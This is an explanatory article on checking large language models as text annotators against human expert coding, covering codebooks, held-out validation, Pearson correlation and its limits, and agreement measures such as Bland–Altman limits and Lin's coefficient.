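# Checking large language models as text annotators against human expert coding

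## Human coding and how a model is compared with it

Coding, or annotation, means assigning a category or a score to a piece of text according to stated instructions. Social scientists code newspaper articles, parliamentary speeches, social media posts and written survey answers to get numbers they can use to compare groups or run regressions. For most of the method's history people did the coding, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take instructions in ordinary language. Researchers usually justify using a model by having people code a sample of the same texts and showing that the model's codes resemble theirs.

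### One answer, two coders

One small example is the survey experiment in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Participants read a story, or wrote one with an AI system's help, about how cuts to science funding or an attack on satellites might affect ordinary life. They then wrote what had and had not been effective about the exercise. The researchers suspected that some participants' attitudes had been settled beforehand, so the story was unlikely to change them, and wanted to count these participants.

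Coding required a codebook, a written document that defines the categories and how to apply them. A coder marks "prior familiarity" as 1 if the participant held a settled view, for or against, before the study. The coder also marks 1 if the participant already knew about the issue or its risks, so that the task brought nothing new. Doubting that the scenario would ever happen does not count, and neither does personal experience without a settled view.

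Suppose someone gives this invented answer: "I knew GPS ran on satellites, but I'd never thought about my bank card." One coder marks 1 because the writer was already aware of the issue. The other marks 0 because the task clearly brought up something new. They disagree because the codebook entry joins two conditions and the answer meets only one, not because either was careless. They discuss it and add a sentence to the codebook.

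The prior-familiarity code is categorical and has two categories, but other schemes have many more. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) sorts Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey panel into 22 categories, including "incentive", "curiosity" and a catch-all "other". An ordinal code has ranked values. The running example in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) is a rubric that scores the specificity of a student's goal for the week as 0, 1 or 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, a goal that mentions reading all the materials scores 1, and one that names the five assigned articles scores 2. A continuous code is a number on a scale fine enough to treat as a measurement, such as a rating of negativity from 0 to 100.

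The same idea can often take more than one of these forms. Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* that sentiment can be a label (positive, negative, neutral) or a number. The choice determines which statistic can compare two sets of codes. Researchers report some measure of agreement for categories. For continuous scores, they often report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

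Coders also differ in expertise and training. Experts know the subject, like the two survey researchers who coded the German answers and the more senior colleague who settled their disagreements. Trained coders, often students, learn one codebook and practise on sample texts before they start. Crowd coders work on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and usually get no help beyond the instructions. Crowd codes cost less and tend to be noisier, which Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, attribute to less training, less expertise and weaker incentives to pay attention.

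Published papers often leave it unclear how their coders prepared. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 computational linguistics papers. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for 18.7%. Readers can therefore rarely tell from the word "expert" in a methods section whether the coders had practised with the codebook.

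### Reliability and validity

The construct is what the codes are meant to measure. In the running case, it is whether an attitude was settled before the study, which nobody can observe directly. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the codes measure the construct. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whom Nakamura and colleagues quote, includes both in the definition of content analysis, which aims to make "replicable and valid inferences from texts".

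A coding can be reliable without being valid. Under the rule "mark 1 if the answer contains the word *already*", any two coders, or a coder and a computer, would agree on every answer. But they would mark "I already wait months for an appointment", which describes an experience and not a settled view, and they would miss "my mind was made up". Nakamura and colleagues use keyword counting to argue that mechanical rules are trivially easy to replicate but usually lose part of the concept, while holistic reading captures more of it but depends more on the individual reader. Validity does require reliability, though, because codes that change with the coder cannot track anything in the text very well.

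LLMs can repeat their own codes so closely that it is easy to overlook how often they disagree with human coders. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran each of their models twice over the same answers. Mistral NeMo, an open model, returned identical codes both times. With a prompt that listed only the category names, those codes matched the human ones on 60% of answers.

Agreement among different models has the same limit. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three LLMs from three companies to code 756 free-text student responses and accepted the 58.9% on which all three agreed. The paper states that this establishes the reliability of the machine coding, not its validity against human judgment. Models trained on much the same text may well misread a response in the same way.

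### The usual check, step by step

Researchers can't observe the construct directly, so they compare the model's codes with the best human codes they can get. Many papers call these human codes the "gold standard" or "ground truth", but "reference codes" is a safer name because it doesn't imply that they are correct.

Ashkinaze and colleagues first had two raters draft a codebook and calibrate it in three rounds. In each round, the raters independently coded 20 new answers, compared their labels, discussed every disagreement and revised the wording. After the third round they no longer disagreed about how to apply the codebook, so they froze it, and one of them (Rater A) adapted it into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each text.

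People then code a sample of the corpus, ideally a random one so that the result applies to the rest of the corpus. Von der Heyde and colleagues drew 5,072 answers from about 25,000. A random sample may contain few examples of a rare category. In the running case, the model marked only 10.3% of answers as showing a settled attitude, so 200 random answers would have included about 20 positive cases. To get more positive cases, Ashkinaze and colleagues drew 100 answers at random and another 100 with a higher share of answers that a draft prompt had flagged.

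Next, the researchers split the coded sample and use one part to develop the prompt. They run the prompt, read the disagreements and revise it. With Fang and colleagues' first prompt for the goal-specificity rubric, the model scored seven of ten conversations exactly one point above the expert. In its explanations, it gave goals credit for being measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from being specific. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.222. After several rounds of more precise instructions, it reached 0.894.

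That second number comes from the development stage, and a paper should not report such a number as its result. Trying many prompts on the same coded texts and keeping the best one partly selects for luck. If ten prompts would each match the human code on 80% of all texts, each will score a few points above or below 80% on a sample of 100 coded texts. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86%. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same texts, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the best prompt's score will still tend to be too high.

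The remedy is a held-out set of human-coded texts that the researchers put aside while they work on the prompt and use once at the end. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the coded texts for exploring, 40–60% for choosing among a fixed list of candidate prompts and 20–30% for the final test. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of codebooks for LLM annotation, used 573 documents for development and a separate 1,045 for the test in its larger application, on reports of political violence.

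Ashkinaze and colleagues had both raters code all 200 validation answers without seeing the model's labels, and the 200 included none of the 60 calibration answers. They reported Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Pair | Disagreements in all 200 answers | Kappa | Disagreements in the 100 random answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A and Rater B | 15 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.80 |
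| Model and Rater A | 8 | 0.91 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Model and Rater B | 17 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.66 |

On the full set, the model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. It came closer to Rater A, who had written the prompt. The model did less well on the random half, which is the half that resembles the corpus. The authors warn that choosing answers by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model. The random half, however, held only about ten positive cases, and the interval around the 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.93, so the model might be as good as a second rater or noticeably worse.

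Researchers use the model's coding of the whole corpus in the analysis only after that step. In this study, they sent each of the 1,264 answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in a separate request. The model coded 13.7% of the answers about science funding and 6.5% of those about satellites as showing signs of a settled attitude. The researchers used this difference to help explain why their stories moved opinion on satellites more.

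### From content analysis to ChatGPT

Researchers were comparing automated text annotation with human coding before LLMs existed. Content analysis was first done by human readers, but collections of news articles and party manifestos soon became too large to code by hand. Researchers turned to dictionaries, which count words from a list, and later to supervised classifiers, which learn a category from texts that people have already coded. Because both were crude substitutes for reading, researchers naturally measured them against hand coding and, as Nakamura and colleagues describe, treated any disagreement as the algorithm's mistake. Classifiers also took a lot of work to set up. An earlier team that worked on the German survey question needed about 5,000 hand-coded answers to train one.

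LLMs removed that requirement, since a researcher could paste in the codebook and begin. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tested the idea on ChatGPT's predecessor. A few months later, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made it famous with *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They had trained political science students, MTurk workers and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) annotate 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content, using the same written instructions. With the students' codes as the benchmark, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers on average. Each ChatGPT annotation cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

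Accuracy was computed only on texts where both students had agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. The reported "intercoder agreement" was 56% for MTurk workers, 79% for the students, and 91% or 97% for ChatGPT, depending on a setting that controls randomness. The human figures compare two different people, but ChatGPT's compare two runs of the same model, so they measure only its reliability. On the simple question of whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets, which was good for a model given no examples but far from good enough to replace the students.

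Other results from that year were mixed. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists several favourable ones, including Petter Törnberg's finding that GPT-4 labelled political tweets better than human annotators did. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes*. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024), reviewing this early work, cites a warning that ChatGPT is inconsistent from one run to the next and repeats the advice to validate every task separately.

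Models now need to be compared with careful human coders, because outperforming crowd workers is no longer much of a test. In 2026, Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models recode texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with doctoral students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers did markedly worse. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, is one of the more rigorous comparisons of this kind. The team froze its codebook before the model produced the final labels, and two people then independently coded the same 100 papers without seeing those labels. They matched each other on 65.9% of the codes in a 22-way scheme, and the model matched them on 67.0% to 81.8%. On a random sample of 350 more human-coded cases, kappa was 0.72.

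In practice, validation is patchier. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 papers that used an LLM as a measuring instrument, for 50 tasks in total. The papers reported no validation for eight of those tasks. For the rest, they mostly offered one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with existing codes, and some of the human samples were very small, including one of 50 posts out of 68,000. These are early papers and practice may have improved since, but later authors in those journals are likely to copy them.

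## Pearson correlation with expert scores

Researchers who use a model to score text usually report the Pearson correlation, r, between its scores and the experts'. Counting exact agreements works when coders sort texts into categories, but it is too strict for numerical scores. If an expert rates an article's negativity at 62 out of 100 and a model rates it at 58, the count treats this small difference as a disagreement.

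### The formula

Let x be the expert's scores for a set of texts, y the model's scores for the same texts, and x̄ and ȳ the two averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means adding up over all the texts. Suppose an expert gives five articles the scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a model gives them 20, 25, 60, 65 and 80. Both average 50. The first article is 40 points below the expert's average and 30 below the model's, so it adds (−40) × (−30) = 1,200 to the top of the fraction. All five articles together add 3,200. The bottom, which is the largest total that these two spreads allow, comes to about 3,317, so r is 0.96.

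A text raises Pearson's r when the model and the expert both score it above their own averages or both score it below, and lowers r when one scores it above and the other below. If r is 1, the points on a scatterplot of the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and if r is 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one set from the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that a straight line predicts from the other, so an r of 0.80 corresponds to 64%. Some studies report Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores.

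Since r compares each score only with the average of its own set, the two sets need not share a scale, which is a large part of its appeal. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) could compare a model's 0-to-100 ratings of senators' tweets with a score on a different scale, which political scientists derive from the senators' votes. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, defend correlations on similar grounds: indices of agreement assume that raters are interchangeable and use the scale alike, which isn't true of a model and a panel of people. Correlation was also already familiar to psychologists, who have long validated a new test by correlating it with an established one, and a model's scores for empathy or negativity look like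 one more new test. The drawback is that a model that rates every text 15 points too high has the same r as it would without that error.

### Published benchmarks

A widely cited early result is that of Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They tested three OpenAI models on 15 datasets with 47,925 human-coded texts in 12 languages. The correlations, however, come from only one of those datasets, 213 news headlines that people had rated from 1 to 7 for sentiment, anger, fear, joy and sadness. The other datasets had categories. On the headlines, GPT-4 Turbo correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, depending on the emotion, and dictionary methods at 0.22 to 0.30. (The main text calls these figures r, but the table of results labels them Spearman correlations.)

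The gap between the model and the dictionaries is far too wide to be due to chance in a sample of 213 headlines. It reflects only how well each matches human readers, though, and Rathje and colleagues point out that the makers of one dictionary validated it against people's behaviour and self-reports.

Le Mens and Gallego found higher correlations. They asked models to place texts on a scale such as "extremely left" to "extremely right" in four settings: 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, the combined tweets of about 100 senators, 18 British party manifestos, and 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with the benchmark in each setting, but only the manifestos had expert codes as the benchmark. The individual tweets and the speeches were compared with average ratings from online crowd workers,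 and the senators' combined tweets with their votes.

For manifestos and senators, the model's score is also an average over many sentences or tweets. Averaging largely cancels errors on single sentences, so an r above 0.90 for whole manifestos does not imply a similarly high r for single sentences. Le Mens and Gallego warn against using these results to justify skipping validation in other domains.

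In medicine the correlations are lower and vary more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which an LLM scored text, usually another AI system's answers, for qualities such as accuracy, safety or empathy. It compared correlations with expert scores for 13 of these studies, ten Pearson and three Spearman, and found a range of 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The correlation was 0.92 for GPT-4 scoring a structured test of clinical skills and 0.48 for GPT-4o scoring counselling responses. The low values were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical text scored on several dimensions at once.

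Recent models can do much better on tasks with a marking scheme. In *What a difference two years make* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked a handwritten physics exam, and its scores correlated with the reference marks at about r = 0.97 (the square root of the reported R² of 0.94).

Ranking these models or tasks by r would be a mistake. Counselling responses may be harder than physics problems for a model to score, but they are also harder for experts, and either difficulty lowers r. The value of r also depends on how much the texts differ from one another and, in small studies, on which texts were sampled.

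### Why noisy experts cap r

Experts make mistakes, get tired and read the same scale differently. Classical test theory, the standard way to handle this, treats each expert's score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average score that a very large number of such experts would give. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true scores. If two experts are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of one expert's scores, because the true scores are all they share.

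Suppose that two experts' scores correlate at 0.45. A measure that reproduced the true scores exactly would then correlate with either expert's scores at √0.45, or about 0.67. Noise in one expert's scores lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67, and noise in both experts' scores lowers it to 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45. So although an r of 0.65 against one such expert looks mediocre, it means the measure is nearly perfect.

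Averaging several experts' scores raises the cap on a model's correlation with the expert score, because the experts' errors partly cancel. If one expert has reliability ρ, the mean of k experts has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), by the Spearman–Brown formula. For three experts who correlate at 0.45, the reliability of the mean is 0.71, and the cap rises to √0.71, about 0.84.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of their mean | Highest r a perfect measure can reach | r that one more such expert would reach |
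|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The last column uses a second result from *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026). If a scorer is exactly as noisy as one expert, their correlation with the panel's mean score should equal the square root of the product of one expert's reliability and the mean's reliability.

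Uto tested the theory on 1,000 simulated essays whose true scores were known. At the highest level of noise, two simulated raters agreed at only 0.48 on a coefficient that is close to r when both sets of scores have the same average and spread. The true scores still correlated with the raters' mean at 0.80, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The same gap appeared in a collection of real essays by English learners, where pairs of trained raters agreed at about 0.50 on average, against a cap of 0.82. One existing scoring model had correlated with the raters' mean at 0.72 on a somewhat different split of the data, which is better than a second rater would do but below the cap.

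The cap on correlation can be far above what a typical human reaches. In a study of spoken-language tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 samples. Their average fluency score was reliable enough that a perfect measure could correlate with it at 0.99, but a single rater reached only 0.62. Judging whether a model could replace one rater requires the single-rater figure, while judging how much the model could still improve requires the cap.

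Mixing up these figures can make a model look better than it is. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had 16 managers rate ten AI-written business decisions on four qualities. Pairs of managers correlated at only 0.16 on average (Spearman), while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LLM judge, correlated with the managers' mean at 0.72. They conclude that the judge tracks the panel better than the managers track one another. But the 0.16 compares two individuals' noisy ratings, while the 0.72 compares the judge with an average of 16 people, which removes most of the noise. By the formulas above, a single manager of the same quality should correlate with such an average at about 0.34, and a perfect judge at about 0.87. The judge still does much better than a typical manager, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

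Le Mens and Gallego compared both people and GPT-4o with one randomly chosen person on their tweets. Two randomly chosen people correlated at 0.55, while GPT-4o correlated with one person at 0.70, the same as the average of seven other people. With a reliability of 0.55, the highest possible correlation with one person is 0.74, so the model had little left to gain. The same model reached 0.92 against the average of about 20 ratings per tweet, and nearly all of that rise comes from the larger number of people behind the benchmark.

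### Dividing by the cap

Under the same theory, dividing the observed r by the cap estimates what r would have been against noise-free scores. The correction requires an estimate of reliability. Researchers commonly get one by splitting the raters at random into two halves, correlating the halves' averages, and adjusting the result upward with the Spearman–Brown formula.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) illustrates the effect of unreliable human ratings on r. People rated how safe street images looked, and a single rating had an estimated reliability of only 0.14. That would cap r at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image, which capped r at 0.74. The model's observed r was 0.26. Dividing it by 0.74 to correct for noise in the ratings gives 0.36, which is higher but still weak.

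A low r may therefore be due more to the human data than to the model. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings, recommends comparing the model with at least two human datasets where possible. If the human datasets also correlate poorly with each other, the low r is weaker evidence against the model. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which used a single corpus of French essays written for language certification, a model's correlation with the human scores was about 0.90 overall and 0.83 on the essays where the raters agreed only weakly. Noise in the human scores probably explains part of this drop, but essays that raters disagree on may also be harder for a model.

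The model's scores can also be noisy, which further lowers the highest observable r. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and neural networks judge the authenticity of images, gives this maximum as roughly the square root of the product of human and model reliability.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management*, built a chatbot that advises prostate-cancer patients on diet, exercise and similar matters. They had two LLMs, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1, score its answers and those of other chatbots from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Three specialists with at least ten years' experience scored 50 answers in the same way. The specialists' scores correlated with one another at 0.39, 0.46 and 0.47, and with the models' scores at 0.37.

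The models' correlation of 0.37 with expert scores is close to the average correlation of 0.44 between experts. Given how much the experts disagreed, a perfect measure would reach about 0.66 against one of them and 0.84 against the mean of the three. Dividing 0.37 by these limits gives 0.55 if the models were compared with one expert or 0.44 if they were compared with the mean, so even after correction the models track the experts' shared judgment only moderately. Part of the shortfall may be noise in the models' own scores. When DeepSeek-R1 scored the large test set twice, its two rounds correlated at only 0.34, while Qwen3-Max's correlated at 0.69. Because both the model's and the expert's scores are noisy, one round of DeepSeek-R1 could not be expected to exceed about 0.39 against a single expert, even if its average over many rounds were perfect. Averaging several rounds would have been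 an easy improvement, but better evidence about the experts' shared judgment would have required more experts.

The correction assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated, and Uto warns about what happens when they are not. If all the raters favour long essays, for example, averaging does not remove the bias, and their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. A model that measured only quality would then fall short of the calculated cap, while one that also favoured long essays could come closer to it, and its higher r would look like better performance.

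### A narrow range of scores

Texts are easier to put in the right order when they differ a lot. A scorer who is sometimes off by ten points will still separate furious articles from cheerful ones, but if all the articles in a sample are mildly critical, the same errors will mix up the order and lower r.

By definition, r depends on both the spread of the expert scores and the size of the model's errors. Suppose r is 0.90 on a varied sample, and a researcher then keeps only texts whose expert scores have half the spread. If the model's errors stay the same size, r falls to about 0.72, even though the model is no worse at scoring.

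Le Mens and Gallego's tweet data show this. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the crowd average at 0.92 across tweets from both parties, but at only 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. The crowd averages were also somewhat less reliable within each party (0.80 and 0.87, against 0.92 overall), but that accounts for little of the drop. Dividing each correlation by its cap, the square root of the reliability, gives about 0.96 for all the tweets and 0.76 and 0.71 within the parties. The 0.92 mostly reflects the distance between the two parties.

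A model can reach a high overall correlation by learning only to tell the parties apart. Le Mens and Gallego trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to guess which party a tweet's author belonged to, without giving it any left–right ratings. Its scores still correlated with the crowd's left–right ratings at 0.78 overall, but at only 0.44 and 0.56 within the parties. Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM that did receive the left–right question, reached 0.71 overall in one version and 0.29 and 0.34 within the parties. The overall r is relevant to a study that compares Democrats with Republicans, but it is nearly irrelevant to a study of which Democrats have moved left, and a researcher who reports only that number has not validated the measure for the second purpose.

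Pooling scores from several dimensions can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues computed their correlations over all five dimensions together. Qwen3-Max gave the chatbot an average of about 4.6 for comprehensibility and 2.9 for relevance. If the experts also tended to score comprehensibility higher than relevance, that shared tendency raised r, even if the experts and the model disagreed about which answers were more comprehensible.

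The correlation also depends on which texts are left out. The political scientists' prompt let a model answer "NA" when a tweet had no political content, and GPT-4o scored only 557 of the 899. The tweets it skipped had an average of about 12 usable human ratings, compared with 19 for the others, so their benchmark scores were noisier. Skipping them was reasonable, but GPT-4o's correlation of 0.92 covers a different set of tweets from the 0.78 of the party classifier, which scored every tweet.

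For the physics exam, the researchers also calculated R² after removing the parts that their procedure had flagged for human review. This left the AI with 62.8% of the scoring, and R² rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers caution that the totals then counted different amounts of work for different students. A student with more remaining parts tends to have a higher total under any scorer, so some of the correlation reflects how much work was left in.

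### Small samples

Every r comes from a sample of texts, and another sample would have given a different r. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. Since r cannot exceed 1, the interval is lopsided, so statisticians calculate it using Ronald Fisher's transformation. They convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of texts, and convert both results back to r.

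| Texts | 95% interval around an r of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Expert checks often use 50 texts because experts are expensive. With that sample size, either a good model or a fairly ordinary one could produce an observed r of 0.80. With 18 manifestos, an r of 0.90 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.96.

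Small samples also make it hard to tell whether two correlations really differ. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report that their judge's rank correlation with the managers was 0.90 for how well a decision kept to its constraints and 0.53 for how actionable it was. They attribute the lower value to a restricted range, as nearly all the decisions got high marks for actionability. But the managers' average mark for keeping to constraints was even higher (4.66 out of 5, against 4.61), and the correlation there was still 0.90. Each correlation is based on ten decisions, so the approximate intervals are wide, from 0.62 to 0.98 for the first and from −0.15 to 0.87 for the second. They overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

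The interval formula assumes that the texts are independent. The managers' 40 pooled scores come from ten decisions, and the prostate-cancer study has five scores for each answer, so intervals that treat every score as a separate text would be too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of experts. Because the original three specialists' scores correlate at 0.44, three others would quite likely have scored the same 50 answers noticeably differently.

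### Fixed thresholds

Researchers often consider a model good enough to score the rest of the corpus if its Pearson correlation with expert scores (r) is at least 0.80.

If experts correlate with each other at 0.45, even a perfect model falls short of a 0.80 threshold against one expert or the mean of two, and only narrowly passes against the mean of three. The BERT classifier that had only learned to tell Democrats from Republicans nearly passes, at 0.78. A model with r = 0.75 over the whole corpus scores 0.80 or more in about one in five samples of 50 texts. Applying the threshold without considering the raters, the range of scores and the sample size partly rewards researchers for choosing easy constructs and varied texts.

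A fixed threshold for r is less arbitrary when everything else stays constant. If several models score the same texts, and the researcher compares all of them with the same averaged expert scores, a higher r means a closer match, subject to sampling error. A researcher who uses the threshold as an absolute standard should also report the reliability of the reference codes and the maximum r that this reliability allows, r within the groups that the study will compare, and the confidence interval for r. The lower end of the interval should be above the threshold. For an observed r of 0.85 to rule out 0.80, the sample needs about 160 texts.

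The minimum acceptable correlation should depend on how the scores will be used. If a model's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.80 and the errors are random, any correlation between the construct and another variable, such as between a newspaper's negativity and its sales, will appear at 80% of its true size. This may be tolerable for a large effect, but a researcher looking for a correlation of 0.10 would see 0.08 and need over 50% more texts to detect it.

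## What a high correlation can hide

Suppose experts score five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale of negativity, and a model scores the same texts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, so the model passes any threshold for r, yet it doesn't match the experts on any text. If the researcher counts scores of 5 or higher as negative, the experts' scores give one negative text and the model's give three.

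This model has an offset error, meaning it adds the same amount to every score. A model can also have a scale error, where it compresses or stretches the experts' range, for example by scoring the five texts 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Neither error changes r or Spearman's correlation.

### Measuring the distance between scores

Mean absolute error is the average size of a model's errors, ignoring their direction. For the first model it is 2. It is in the units of the scale, so a reader can judge whether it matters, but it does not show whether the model's scores are too high, too low or a mix of both.

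The Bland–Altman limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed for comparing medical measurements, do show this. The researcher subtracts the expert's score from the model's for each text and calculates the mean d and standard deviation s of these differences. The limits are d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s, and about 95% of texts fall between them if the differences are roughly normally distributed. The midpoint is the average offset, and the width shows how much the difference for a single text may vary around it. For the first model both limits are 2, because every difference is exactly 2.

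Lin's concordance coefficient, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, combines everything in one number:

Lin's coefficient = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here cov is the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their own means) and var is the variance. The coefficient is 1 only if the two scores in every pair are identical. For the first model, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the averages are 2 apart, which gives 4 / (2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n gives 0.56.) Lin's coefficient also equals r multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. When r is positive, the coefficient is therefore never larger than r.

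The table adds a third model, which has the right average and spread but puts some texts in the wrong order.

| Model's scores (experts: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | r | Mean difference | Mean absolute error | Bland–Altman limits | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (offset) | 1.00 | +2 | 2.0 | 2 to 2 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 (compressed) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.55 to 1.55 | 0.80 |
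| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 (scattered) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.80 |

The compressed and scattered models have the same Lin's coefficient, but a researcher could correct the compressed model's scores by stretching them, whereas no rescaling would correct the scattered model's. Only r clearly distinguishes the two models, so it is still worth reporting with the other measures. The limits of agreement don't reveal the compression either. To see it, the researcher has to plot each difference against the average of the two scores. The plot would show that the model scores too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top.

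Like r, Lin's coefficient depends on how much the texts vary. A constant offset of ten points on a 100-point scale gives a coefficient of 0.89 if the expert scores have a standard deviation of 20, and 0.33 if it is 5. Mean absolute error, by contrast, can look good when scores vary little. With a standard deviation of 5, a model that gave every text the average expert score would be off by only about four points, but its scores would not show which texts rank higher.

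Many papers report an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, ICC(A,1), which is nearly the same as Lin's coefficient for two sets of scores. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated clinical communication on dimensions such as empathy. Its r with the average human rating was 0.759 and the ICC was 0.746. These values are so close that offset and scale errors can have lowered the ICC only slightly.

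Unlike r, these measures require both sets of scores to be on the same scale, so they can't be used with benchmarks such as senators' votes.

### Offsets in published comparisons

Many papers report only a correlation. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies and took a weighted kappa (an agreement coefficient that penalises large disagreements more than small ones) from 38 of them and a correlation from 22. The correlations were slightly higher, which the review attributes to correlation measuring association rather than exact agreement. But the two measures came from different studies with different essays, so the gap is only weak evidence that correlations hide consistent offsets between model and human scores.

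Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A condition-aware retrieval-augmented decision support framework for tomato cultivation management*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to growers' questions out of 10, and two people with horticultural training scored a sample of 40. The correlation averaged 0.75 over three qualities, but the model's scores were 0.42 points higher on average. The model ranked the competing systems in the same order as the experts, so the authors accept its scores for comparing systems but not as absolute measures of quality.

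That reasoning requires the offset to be about the same for everything being compared. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used an LLM judge to score work participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The judge's scores exceeded the human ratings by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 for Claude. The difference between these offsets was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the paper concludes that it does not affect its results. It would matter more in a study comparing the two model families. The judge put the GPT work ahead by 0.29 points and the human raters by only 0.12, so more than half of the judge's gap may be due to the unequal offset.

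Errors can also run in one direction for some texts and not for others. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used their company's platform to have GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' survey comments and predict the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given the game. The predictions came within one point 67% of the time. Of the large errors, 86% were too low, and they were concentrated among fans who complained about queues or parking but had enjoyed themselves. The study compared the predictions with the fans' own ratings, not with an expert's reading of the comments, so part of the gap exists because fans did not write down everything that affected their rating. Still, the average prediction would understate how satisfied the fans were.

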